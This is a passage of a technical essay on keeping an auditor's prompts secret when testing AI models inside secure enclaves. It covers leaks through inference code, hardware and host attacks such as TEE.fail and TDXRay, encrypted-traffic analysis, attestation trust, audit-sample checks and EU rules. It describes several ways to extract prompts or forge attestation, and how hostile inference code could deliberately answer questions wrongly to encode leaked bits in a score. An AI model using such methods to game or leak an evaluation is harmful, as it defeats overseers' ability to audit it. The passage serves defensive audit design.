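The hardest route to close is the developer's own inference code, which has to read every prompt in plain text. In the running example, this line hands the secret over:

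```
response = model(prompts[i])
```

The auditor can read the rest of the program and still not know what happens inside `model`. The inference code might save each prompt to a file, log it or send it to another computer. This could happen by accident, because software for serving customers often sends usage reports to a central system, and an engineer might forget to turn the reports off.

Reading the audit code does little to prevent a leak of the auditor's prompts. It mainly protects the developer, which wants to know what the auditor's program will do with its weights. The auditor usually wrote that program and already knows what it does. The risk to its prompts comes from a program that the developer wrote and may not want to show.

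Blocking outbound traffic is more effective because it works even if no one understands the inference code. If the enclave allows only the agreed result to leave, the inference code can copy the prompts any number of times inside the enclave, and the copies will disappear when the enclave shuts down. The auditor then only has to check a small amount of networking and operating system code rather than an entire proprietary system. The allowlist that Trask, Messing and colleagues propose for redacted code follows the same principle.

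Such a block must also cover indirect routes. The weights usually arrive over a network connection, which can often carry data out too. The enclave could load the weights, cut off the inference code's network access, and only then decrypt the prompts. It could also run the inference code in a separate compartment that can only receive a prompt and return a response.

With these protections in place, the bit counts apply even to hostile inference code. Such code could deliberately answer some questions wrongly so that the final score encoded a message about the prompts. But an exact accuracy figure can carry at most 10 bits, and the developer would have to falsify its own score to send the message. If the result goes only to the auditor, the developer doesn't receive the message until the auditor publishes it.

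The 2026 pilots achieved only part of this. Google's software for serving the model communicated with the rest of the system through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine without using a network. This is sensible, but it doesn't by itself prevent a program from opening other connections. AVERI also accepted that some of Google's inference code would stay closed to inspection and outside any allowlist.

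AVERI therefore had to rely more on the enclave to keep the prompts inside. The technical report explains in general terms why outbound traffic has to be restricted, but it doesn't describe the rules that applied to Google's closed code in the pilot. Google also handled the attestation, so AVERI was trusting the company under audit for part of the software and part of the evidence about what software was running.

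Accepting this was reasonable for a first trial. The prompts came from a reserve set, so a leak would not have compromised the ones MLCommons uses for its official tests, and Google had little to gain from stealing prompts in a public demonstration of its own security. A government institute would have much more to lose if it used the same setup for a classified weapons test that it planned to repeat for years. It would have good reason to insist on a published outbound policy and on having someone other than the developer verify the attestation.

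The table sets out each route with its main defence.

| Route | What it can reveal | Defence | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released scores | Up to 10 bits per exact score | Coarser results, a limit on runs, the Ladder or a reusable holdout, retiring prompts | A few bits per run, which may be enough to identify the subject |
| Marks or responses for each item | Up to 1,000 bits, or the prompts themselves | Sending them only to the auditor | Anything the auditor later publishes |
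| Text of the code | Subject, format and scoring rule | Neutral names, with topic words and answer lists moved to the hidden inputs | The general kind of test |
| Mock data | Subject and style of the real prompts | Inventing it from the format alone, or naming a standard interface | The format |
| Error messages and logs | The text that caused an error, or every prompt | Fixed error codes, and logs without contents | Whether the run succeeded |
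| Run length and batch counts | Number and length of prompts and responses | Fixed batches and a fixed release time | Signals from the hardware and network |
| Stored activations | Exact prompts | Processing them inside the enclave, then deleting them | Whatever the short result carries |
| Inference code | Every prompt | Blocking outbound traffic and isolating the code | Flaws in the block, and code that nobody outside the developer has inspected |

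## Leaks through hardware, timing and the machine's operator

Counting the bits in a score measures only what the audit code releases. A computer running that code can also leak information through a *side channel*, a route other than the program's output. For example, it takes longer to process long prompts, reads different parts of its memory for different words, and sends more data for longer responses. None of this appears in the program's text, so both sides can read the running example, agree that it releases one number, and still miss a side channel.

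How much information leaks depends on who is watching. An eavesdropper on the network sees only encrypted traffic. The machine's operator controls the software around the enclave, and the operator's staff can physically open the machine.

### Attacks that need physical access

In autumn 2025, two groups of university researchers published three attacks on enclaves: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three require physical access to the machine. WireTap and Battering RAM work only on servers with DDR4 memory, but TEE.fail also works on the newer DDR5 (The Hacker News, 2025). Researchers used TEE.fail to extract secret keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the technologies used in the 2026 pilots and the 2024 trial. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a description of the attack as cheap, simple and taking three minutes.

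Some of the extracted keys were attestation keys from fully updated machines. Someone with such a key can sign a valid report for software that isn't running in an enclave. The researchers also used the keys to get around Nvidia's protection for GPUs. In the running example, the auditor could find the signature, the nonce and every hash correct, and still send its 1,000 prompts to an ordinary computer whose operator could read them and make up the score.

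| Attack | Protection affected | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX (an older enclave design) on 3rd-generation Xeon processors | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX on 3rd-generation Xeon, and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 | Out of scope for both makers, though a setting on some newer Intel chips adds protection |
| TEE.fail | Intel enclaves on 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, and AMD SEV-SNP | Out of scope for both makers |

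"Out of scope" means the makers never promised to stop such attacks. Intel says its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access, and it did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel kept to that position after the third attack. AMD announced in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it would not release fixes for Battering RAM, and in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it would not release fixes for TEE.fail.

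AMD did fix a different flaw that requires physical access, releasing updates in December 2025 even though that attack was also out of scope, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. That flaw was in firmware, which a maker can update. The 2025 attacks exploit how the processor encrypts memory, and Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. An earlier Intel design for consumer computers resisted such attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) similarly describes makers across the industry giving up physical resistance to keep overhead low.

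These findings undercut two claims by Trask, Messing and colleagues: that a cloud company could break the protection only by colluding with the chip manufacturer, and that inspecting the memory would reveal nothing. TEE.fail showed that someone with access to the machine can extract the keys without the manufacturer's help. TEE.fail had been public for about ten months when Google announced the 2026 pilots, but the technical report does not cite it.

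### Attacks through the host's software

An operator may not need to open the machine to learn its inputs. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) inferred the prompts sent to a Llama model inside an Intel TDX enclave by observing its pattern of memory use from outside. Before a language model can process a prompt, a program called a *tokenizer* looks up each piece of text in a table. Which part of the table it reads depends on the text, so the pattern of reads reveals the prompt even though the memory stays encrypted. According to *OTRO* (2026), the reconstructed prompts were over 90% similar to the originals across several families of models.

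*TDXRay* (2026) reports Intel's reply that programmers can prevent this by following Intel's guidance when writing the software inside the enclave. It also reports that AMD classes the techniques as known and out of scope, and that AMD recommends constant-time code, whose running time doesn't depend on secret data. *OTRO* proposes a tokenizer that hides which table entries it reads.

In an audit, the auditor has to rely on the developer to follow that advice, because the tokenizer is normally part of the developer's inference code. Some of Google's inference code was closed in the 2026 pilots, so AVERI may have had no way to check whether the tokenizer followed Intel's guidance. Google knew of the problem, since some of the TDXRay researchers work there.

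A second attack from 2026, Fabricked, affects AMD's SEV-SNP. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack lets a malicious host read and change an enclave's memory and forge attestation reports, again without physical access. The researchers claim that it works every time.

### When the developer owns the data centre

Cloud companies guard their data centres closely, which protects most customers well against physical attacks. A bank that rents an enclave is mainly worried about strangers, and the cloud company has little reason to attack its own client. But when an auditor tests the cloud company's own model, the guards work for the organisation that isn't supposed to see the auditor's prompts. That company already has the model's weights, so almost all of the risk falls on the auditor.

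A deliberate attack on a routine benchmark still seems unlikely. Google would have risked the reputation of its whole cloud business for a set of test prompts, and several employees might have had to keep the attack secret. But this argument relies on incentives, much like the argument for trusting a developer that promises not to keep prompts sent to its API. The enclave does more to prevent accidents. Prompts that never appear in an ordinary log can't accidentally end up in the next training run, and stealing them from an enclave takes planning.

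### What encrypted traffic reveals

Encryption hides the content of a message but not its size. Chatbots usually send a response a few words at a time, so an eavesdropper can record the size of each packet and the gap before the next one.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this record reveals a prompt's topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering questions from the encrypted traffic alone. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines finding the target questions with avoiding false alarms.

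They also estimated that if only one conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering, an eavesdropper could pick out a fifth of those conversations for 17 models without any false alarms. This estimate is extrapolated from a much smaller test, and real traffic would be messier. Google's Gemini models leaked less, scoring 82% to 84%, possibly because Google sends more words in each packet.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten small open models. Their classifier used the traffic to identify the model with 97.7% accuracy and the category of prompt with 76.7% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing among the six categories. It also identified which of ten types of task a group of AI agents was working on together, with up to 90.7% accuracy. The classifier chose from a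 fixed list it had trained on, which is easier than the task a real eavesdropper would face.

A developer would find this easier than most, because it can run its own model on as many practice prompts as it likes. In the running example, the developer has nothing to record, since the enclave sends out only the final score. The danger arises when responses leave the enclave, as they did in the 2026 pilots so that AVERI's staff could grade them. If an enclave sends each response as the model writes it, the developer can record the size and time of every packet that crosses its network.

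### Padding, batching and fixed-length runs

McDonald and Bar Or tried three defences on GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that proved unusually hard to protect.

| Defence | Classifier's score before | Classifier's score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% | Some extra traffic |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | The text arrives in bursts |
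| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Sending five or more tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the other models McDonald and Bar Or tried. OpenAI and Microsoft have adopted random padding, which the two researchers think probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques.

An audit can hide the length and timing of responses better than a chatbot can, because nobody is waiting to read them. The enclave can collect all the responses, pad each one to the maximum length, and send them in a single encrypted file at a fixed time. With a limit of 500 tokens per response, 1,000 padded responses would take up only about 2.3 megabytes.

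Hiding response times adds more overhead. Servers often store their work on text they have already processed, so a quick response can show that someone else recently sent the same text. *Isonomy* (2026) found that padding response times to a fixed schedule protected well only when it added between 0.83 and about 2 seconds to each request, or 14 to 33 minutes for 1,000 prompts sent one after another. *Mirage* (2026) reduces the delay by padding selectively. An ordinary user's repeated text took 44 milliseconds under its default setting, compared with 476 when every response was padded. *Isonomy* argues that this default still allows each account one unpadded test of any given text. An auditor whose enclave serves nobody else avoids the problem, provided that the stored work is deleted at shutdown.

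None of this hides the work from the host, which may be able to see when the processors are busy. To also hide the length of each response from the host, the code would have to make the model generate dummy tokens up to the limit every time. If responses average 100 tokens and the limit is 500, this step needs about five times as much computing. Single-letter answers need almost no extra computing.

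### Models spread over many GPUs

The largest models run on many GPUs, which constantly exchange intermediate results. After the 2024 trial, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned that the timing of these exchanges could leak proprietary information about a model, and called for research into this before audits move to larger clusters. For example, the timing might reveal how the developer has divided the model between machines. If different parts of the model specialise in different kinds of text, it might also reveal something about the prompts.

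Encrypting the links helps only partly, because the timing and volume of traffic remain visible. NVIDIA offers a protected mode for servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs that leaves the direct links between the GPUs unencrypted to improve speed. Its newer B200 and B300 systems support encrypted links across up to eight GPUs. The 2026 pilots didn't face this problem because they used a single GPU.

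### Who vouches for the enclave

An auditor that accepts an attestation report trusts the chip maker to protect its signing keys, the operating system's publisher to have built it from the released source code, and whoever checks the report to give the result honestly. Since the physical attacks of 2025, the auditor also has to trust anyone with physical access to the machine.

In the 2026 pilots, Google filled all of these roles except the chip makers', and outsiders could not reproduce the operating system because Google's signing keys were private. Trask, Messing and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, disclose both problems and leave them to future work. They say outsiders have validated the process that builds the operating system, but acknowledge that relying on Google's attestation services "increases the trust placed in it".

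This falls short of their own standard that nobody should have to rely on a central verification service. The 2024 trial came closer in one respect, because Microsoft and Nvidia ran the attestation services and neither was a party to the audit. However, Microsoft also hosted the enclave.

### Neutral hosts, separate verifiers and a second chip maker

The lack of independent verification is the easiest of these problems to fix. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues note that anyone can run an attestation service, as long as the parties trust whoever runs it. Intel offers one that covers TDX processors together with H100 GPUs, the combination used in the 2026 pilots. Using it would not require the auditor to trust another organisation, since the auditor already has to trust Intel's chip. Google could also make the unsigned part of its operating system reproducible and attach the signature afterwards,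 so that outsiders could compare everything except the signature.

However, a separate verifier can't detect a report signed with a stolen key. To guard against that, the enclave has to run somewhere the developer's staff can't reach. The 2024 design allows a third party to host it, but *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that ordinary attestation doesn't show a remote customer whether a report comes from the expected data centre or from another location.

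In Sakurai's remedy, the owner of a data centre signs a certificate for each processor's unique identification number. The auditor checks that the number in the attestation report matches one on the owner's list, which takes about 5 milliseconds on an Intel TDX machine. Intel has a similar scheme for its own chips, and AMD has one for registered cloud companies. These schemes prove only who manages the machine, and Sakurai's design assumes that the owner is honest. A certificate from a cloud company with no stake in the result would therefore be valuable, but one showing that Google owned the machine in the 2026 pilots would not have reassured AVERI.

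A neutral host moves some of the risk to the developer, because another company's staff could attack the machine holding its weights. Google avoided this risk by using its own cloud. For a developer's most capable model, the two sides might agree to use a locked room in the developer's data centre that neither can enter alone, with cameras and seals on the machines.

Using chips from more than one maker helps prevent false results but doesn't help keep the prompts secret. If the auditor runs the same test on an Intel machine and an AMD machine, a forger has to defeat both to produce matching scores. But the prompts are now in two places, and a thief needs to break into only one. Secret sharing would solve this, but it would require multi-party computation, which has a high overhead. The makers' weaknesses also aren't fully independent, since TEE.fail worked against both Intel and AMD, and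 most large models would need Nvidia's GPUs on either machine.

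## Checking an auditor whose inputs are secret

The better an enclave hides the auditor's prompts, the harder it is for anyone else to check their quality. Suppose the model in the running example scores 60% and needs 70% to pass. The developer may suspect that the answer key contains mistakes, that many questions have little to do with the subject, or that the auditor chose questions this model was likely to fail. The developer has read the code and can confirm that the loop ran as approved, but it can't contest specific questions because it hasn't seen them.

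The public has a similar complaint, because outsiders can't repeat a test without its questions. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members of the international network of AI safety institutes agree that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable. *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers* objects that a private benchmark requires people to trust a single organisation.

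Trask, Messing and colleagues call public trust in benchmarks a core question in AI evaluation. Their enclave reduces suspicion that the test questions leaked, but not that they were badly written.

### Faults in well-known tests

Faulty questions are common even in widely used tests. In SWE-Bench Pro, models add features to real software projects, and their code is checked with tests they can't see. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended it as the replacement for that older benchmark. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken.

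An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these to be broken, while software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, so they rejected working code. The running example could fail in the same way if it rejected "12.0" because the key has "12". The developer could spot that risk by reading the code, but it would have no way to spot a key that wrongly lists "13".

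Other tests accepted incomplete work. The best models scored about 80% on SWE-Bench Pro, so they must have passed dozens of the broken tasks. A developer is unlikely to complain about errors in its favour, including a wrong answer key that makes its model look safer in a test for dangerous abilities. Checks on the auditor therefore can't depend only on the developer's appeals.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, is closer to a secret audit because only 12 of its 338 problems are public. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch estimated that 7% of the problems had errors at release and knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes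 the corrected version, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, so an auditor's own estimate of its error rate deserves some suspicion. Letting one developer read the questions may not help much either. OpenAI had access to all but 50 of the 300 problems it commissioned, according to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

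### What a published hash proves

A commitment to the prompt file stops the auditor from swapping questions after the run. But if the commitment is a single hash of the whole file, the auditor has to show the entire file to prove in a dispute that one question was in it. The auditor can instead hash each question and answer separately, each with its own secret random value, and later reveal them one at a time. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses this method and reports an overhead of about 67 bytes per item, or 67 kilobytes for 1,000 prompts.

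Separate hashes still don't show whether the questions are good or what the auditor left out. The auditor might have written 5,000 questions, tried them on the developer's public models and kept the 1,000 with the worst results. Choosing hard questions is legitimate if the auditor reports it, but the score measures the model's performance on hard questions, not on the subject as a whole. To guard against this, the auditor could publish its selection method along with the hashes.

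### Review under secrecy

An independent reviewer could read all 1,000 prompts before the run, under a confidentiality agreement, and publish an opinion on their quality. This is the most direct check, but it takes a lot of work. OpenAI's engineers did at least 1,430 reviews for 286 tasks, or five per task, and the same standard would require 5,000 reviews for the running example. Each reviewer could also leak the prompts.

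AI reviewers could reduce both problems. A language model running inside an enclave could read every prompt and pass only the suspicious ones to people. OpenAI's engineers agreed with the company's AI-assisted review about the type of fault in 74% of cases. But they examined only tasks that the automated filter had flagged, so the exercise doesn't show how many faults the filter missed. The engineers formed their own view of each task before they saw the automated analysis, a practice worth copying.

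### Disclosing a random sample

After the run, the auditor can also disclose 50 of the 1,000 prompts, chosen at random, and never use them again. Anyone can check them against the published hashes and judge whether the questions are clear, relevant and correctly answered.

If *k* of the *n* prompts are faulty and the auditor discloses *m*, the chance that the sample contains at least one faulty prompt is:

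1 − C(*n* − *k*, *m*) / C(*n*, *m*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If 57 of the 1,000 prompts are faulty, a sample of 50 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If all 50 are sound, the developer can be about 95% confident that no more than 57 (6%) of the other 950 are faulty. Correcting 57 prompts could raise the score by at most 5.7 points. The model in the example missed the pass mark by 10 points, so faulty prompts are unlikely to explain its failure.

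Suppose instead that 5 of the 50 are faulty. The best estimate for the rest is 10%, but the 95% range runs from about 3% to 22%. At 10%, correcting the whole set could raise the score from 60% to as much as 70%, which is the pass mark. A sample of 50 is too small to show whether the corrected score would pass, so the auditor would need to disclose more prompts or submit the whole set to a reviewer.

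| Prompts disclosed, all sound | Faulty prompts that could remain, at 95% confidence | Share of the undisclosed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | About 57 | 6% |
| 100 | About 28 | 3% |
| 200 | About 13 | Under 2% |

Larger samples give more assurance but use up the secret prompts faster. At 50 prompts per audit, half the original set is retired after ten audits. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) recommends continually renewing the tasks in a secret test, which would replace the retired prompts. Each new batch needs its own hashes and check. Developers can use the retired prompts as real examples to practise on. If the prompts concern weapons or cyberattacks, only vetted reviewers should see the sample.

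The auditor shouldn't choose the sample, because it could pick its 50 best questions. The developer could instead name 50 numbers between 1 and 1,000 without knowing which question each number refers to. That would satisfy the developer, but the public might suspect the developer and the auditor of working together.

In Karamuk and colleagues' system, NoCherry, neither party chooses the sample. The auditor registers its list of hashes with several independent servers. A separate network of computers publishes an unpredictable number every three seconds, and a number published shortly after the registration determines the sample. Anyone can repeat the calculation. If the auditor fails to reveal a selected prompt, the check fails.

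An auditor could still cheat by registering several versions of its list, each with the prompts in a different order, and publishing only the most flattering sample. With 10 faulty prompts among 1,000 and a sample of 100, the chance of getting a sample with no faulty prompts is 35% with one attempt and 88% with five. NoCherry therefore requires the parties to agree on a name for the audit in advance, and each server accepts only one list under that name. This works as long as at least one of the required servers is honest.

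In 630 trials, the servers that accepted a list always agreed on which random number to use. Karamuk and colleagues ran these trials on local servers, so the results don't show how the system would perform across a real network or against an auditor determined to cheat.

### Appeals to an arbiter

The developer can challenge particular questions in the disclosed sample. To challenge the others, it needs someone who can read them on its behalf. An arbiter, such as a regulator or a panel of experts, could open the full prompt file, check it against the hashes and decide which questions are faulty. The enclave could then rerun the approved code on the same committed model, leaving those questions out. The arbiter would tell the developer only the corrected score, and the rerun should count towards the agreed limit on runs.

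The arbiter needs to check some of the answers marked right as well as the 400 marked wrong, because a wrong key may have given the model credit for a wrong answer. Reading only the 400 would save time, but any corrections could then only raise the score.

The two sides need to agree beforehand on what counts as a fault and how many faults void the result. Both groups of reviewers at OpenAI examined the same 286 tasks carefully, but their totals differed by 49. A difference that large could decide whether a model near the pass mark passes or fails.

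### Publishing the questions and hiding the answers

An auditor can avoid much of this dispute by publishing its questions and hiding only the answers. In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposed this for tests of dangerous knowledge. Experts write questions with one exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical, and hash each answer together with its question. They then answer one another's questions and hash those answers too. The organiser keeps a question only if enough experts answered it and their hashes match, so it can check for agreement without reading the answers. It then publishes the questions and hashes. To test a model, a developer hashes the model's responses and looks for matches.

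A developer can now object that a question is ambiguous or irrelevant. But it can also hire experts to answer the questions and train its model on their answers, so hashmarks provide much less protection against gaming of individual questions. Bricman acknowledges that the questions may draw attention to dangerous topics and that nothing stops a developer from lying about its score, though an enclave could prevent the lying.

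The main limit is that anyone can hash a guess and compare it with the published hash. A yes-or-no question takes at most two guesses. Bricman suggests a hash function slow enough to take about a minute per guess on one core of an ordinary processor, so a million guesses would take nearly two years. Critics replied that someone with a little expertise could often draw up a much shorter list of likely answers. They also doubted that many questions have a single exact answer among a vast number of possible ones.

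More hardware helps the attacker too, since 1,000 cores could try a million guesses in about 17 hours. Bricman concedes that even a weak language model could speed up the search by ranking the guesses. The hashes in an ordinary secret audit don't have this weakness, because each includes a random value that the auditor keeps secret. A hashmark can't include a secret value, because developers need to compute the same hashes themselves.

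A related method publishes questions whose answers are partly random. For example, a question might ask for 3 times 6, with 1 added or subtracted at random. If the published answer is 19, a model that has never seen it will be right about half the time. A much higher score over many such questions suggests that the model trained on the published answers. *CapBencher* proposes this as a way to publish a benchmark without fully disclosing its true answers. The method helps detect leaks, but a developer who sees 19 still knows the true answer is 18 or 20.

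### What guidance and law require

According to AISI, the international network hasn't settled how much of a test an evaluator should reveal. Canada's innovation department (ISED) contributes to the network's series on good practice, and its *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends openness by default. It says evaluators should state a test's purpose and explain how they score it, including the equation or code, but withhold dangerous material, techniques that would help attackers, and test sets that could end up in training data.

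This advice comes close to disclosing the audit code and hiding the audit inputs. ISED adds that evaluators must withhold a large part of a test set to reduce contamination much, because developers can use released questions to generate similar training data. It suggests that instead of publishing dangerous questions, evaluators describe how they created and validated them, perhaps with invented examples. It also says evaluators can share more with trusted bodies, such as governments, than with the public. These recommendations are not binding.

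Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to investigate large-scale risks or to check compliance when it lacks enough information. The developer has no veto and faces a fine if it refuses access. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons for its request, but Article 92 doesn't require it to disclose the questions or the audit code.

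*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) then set detailed rules, which took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission has to specify the technical access it wants, which can include the model's weights. It can also order the developer to switch off logging of the Commission's activity where necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. That order would help hide prompts sent through a developer's API, but the Commission would have to trust the developer to obey it.

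A duty to state the purpose gives the developer much less than a duty to disclose the questions. If the Commission says it is investigating whether a model helps with cyberattacks, the developer learns the subject and can object that the test goes beyond it. The developer could then game the test by preparing the model for cyberattack questions in general, but not for the specific questions on the test. It still couldn't show that the answer to a particular question is wrong.

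The developer may gain more access to the questions if the Commission moves towards a fine. After receiving the preliminary findings, it has at least 21 days to reply in writing and can ask for access to the Commission's file. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed. A small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the file without redactions, but they can't pass the contents on to the developer. They could look for faulty questions, as an arbiter would, but they act for the developer and only the Commission can decide the dispute.

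The Commission can still withhold a document in exceptional circumstances, and the right of access doesn't cover the Commission's internal documents. The regulation doesn't specify whether a set of test prompts counts as an internal document. If it counts as one, the developer's experts may have to contest a fine without seeing the prompts, unless the Commission needs to disclose them to prove its case.
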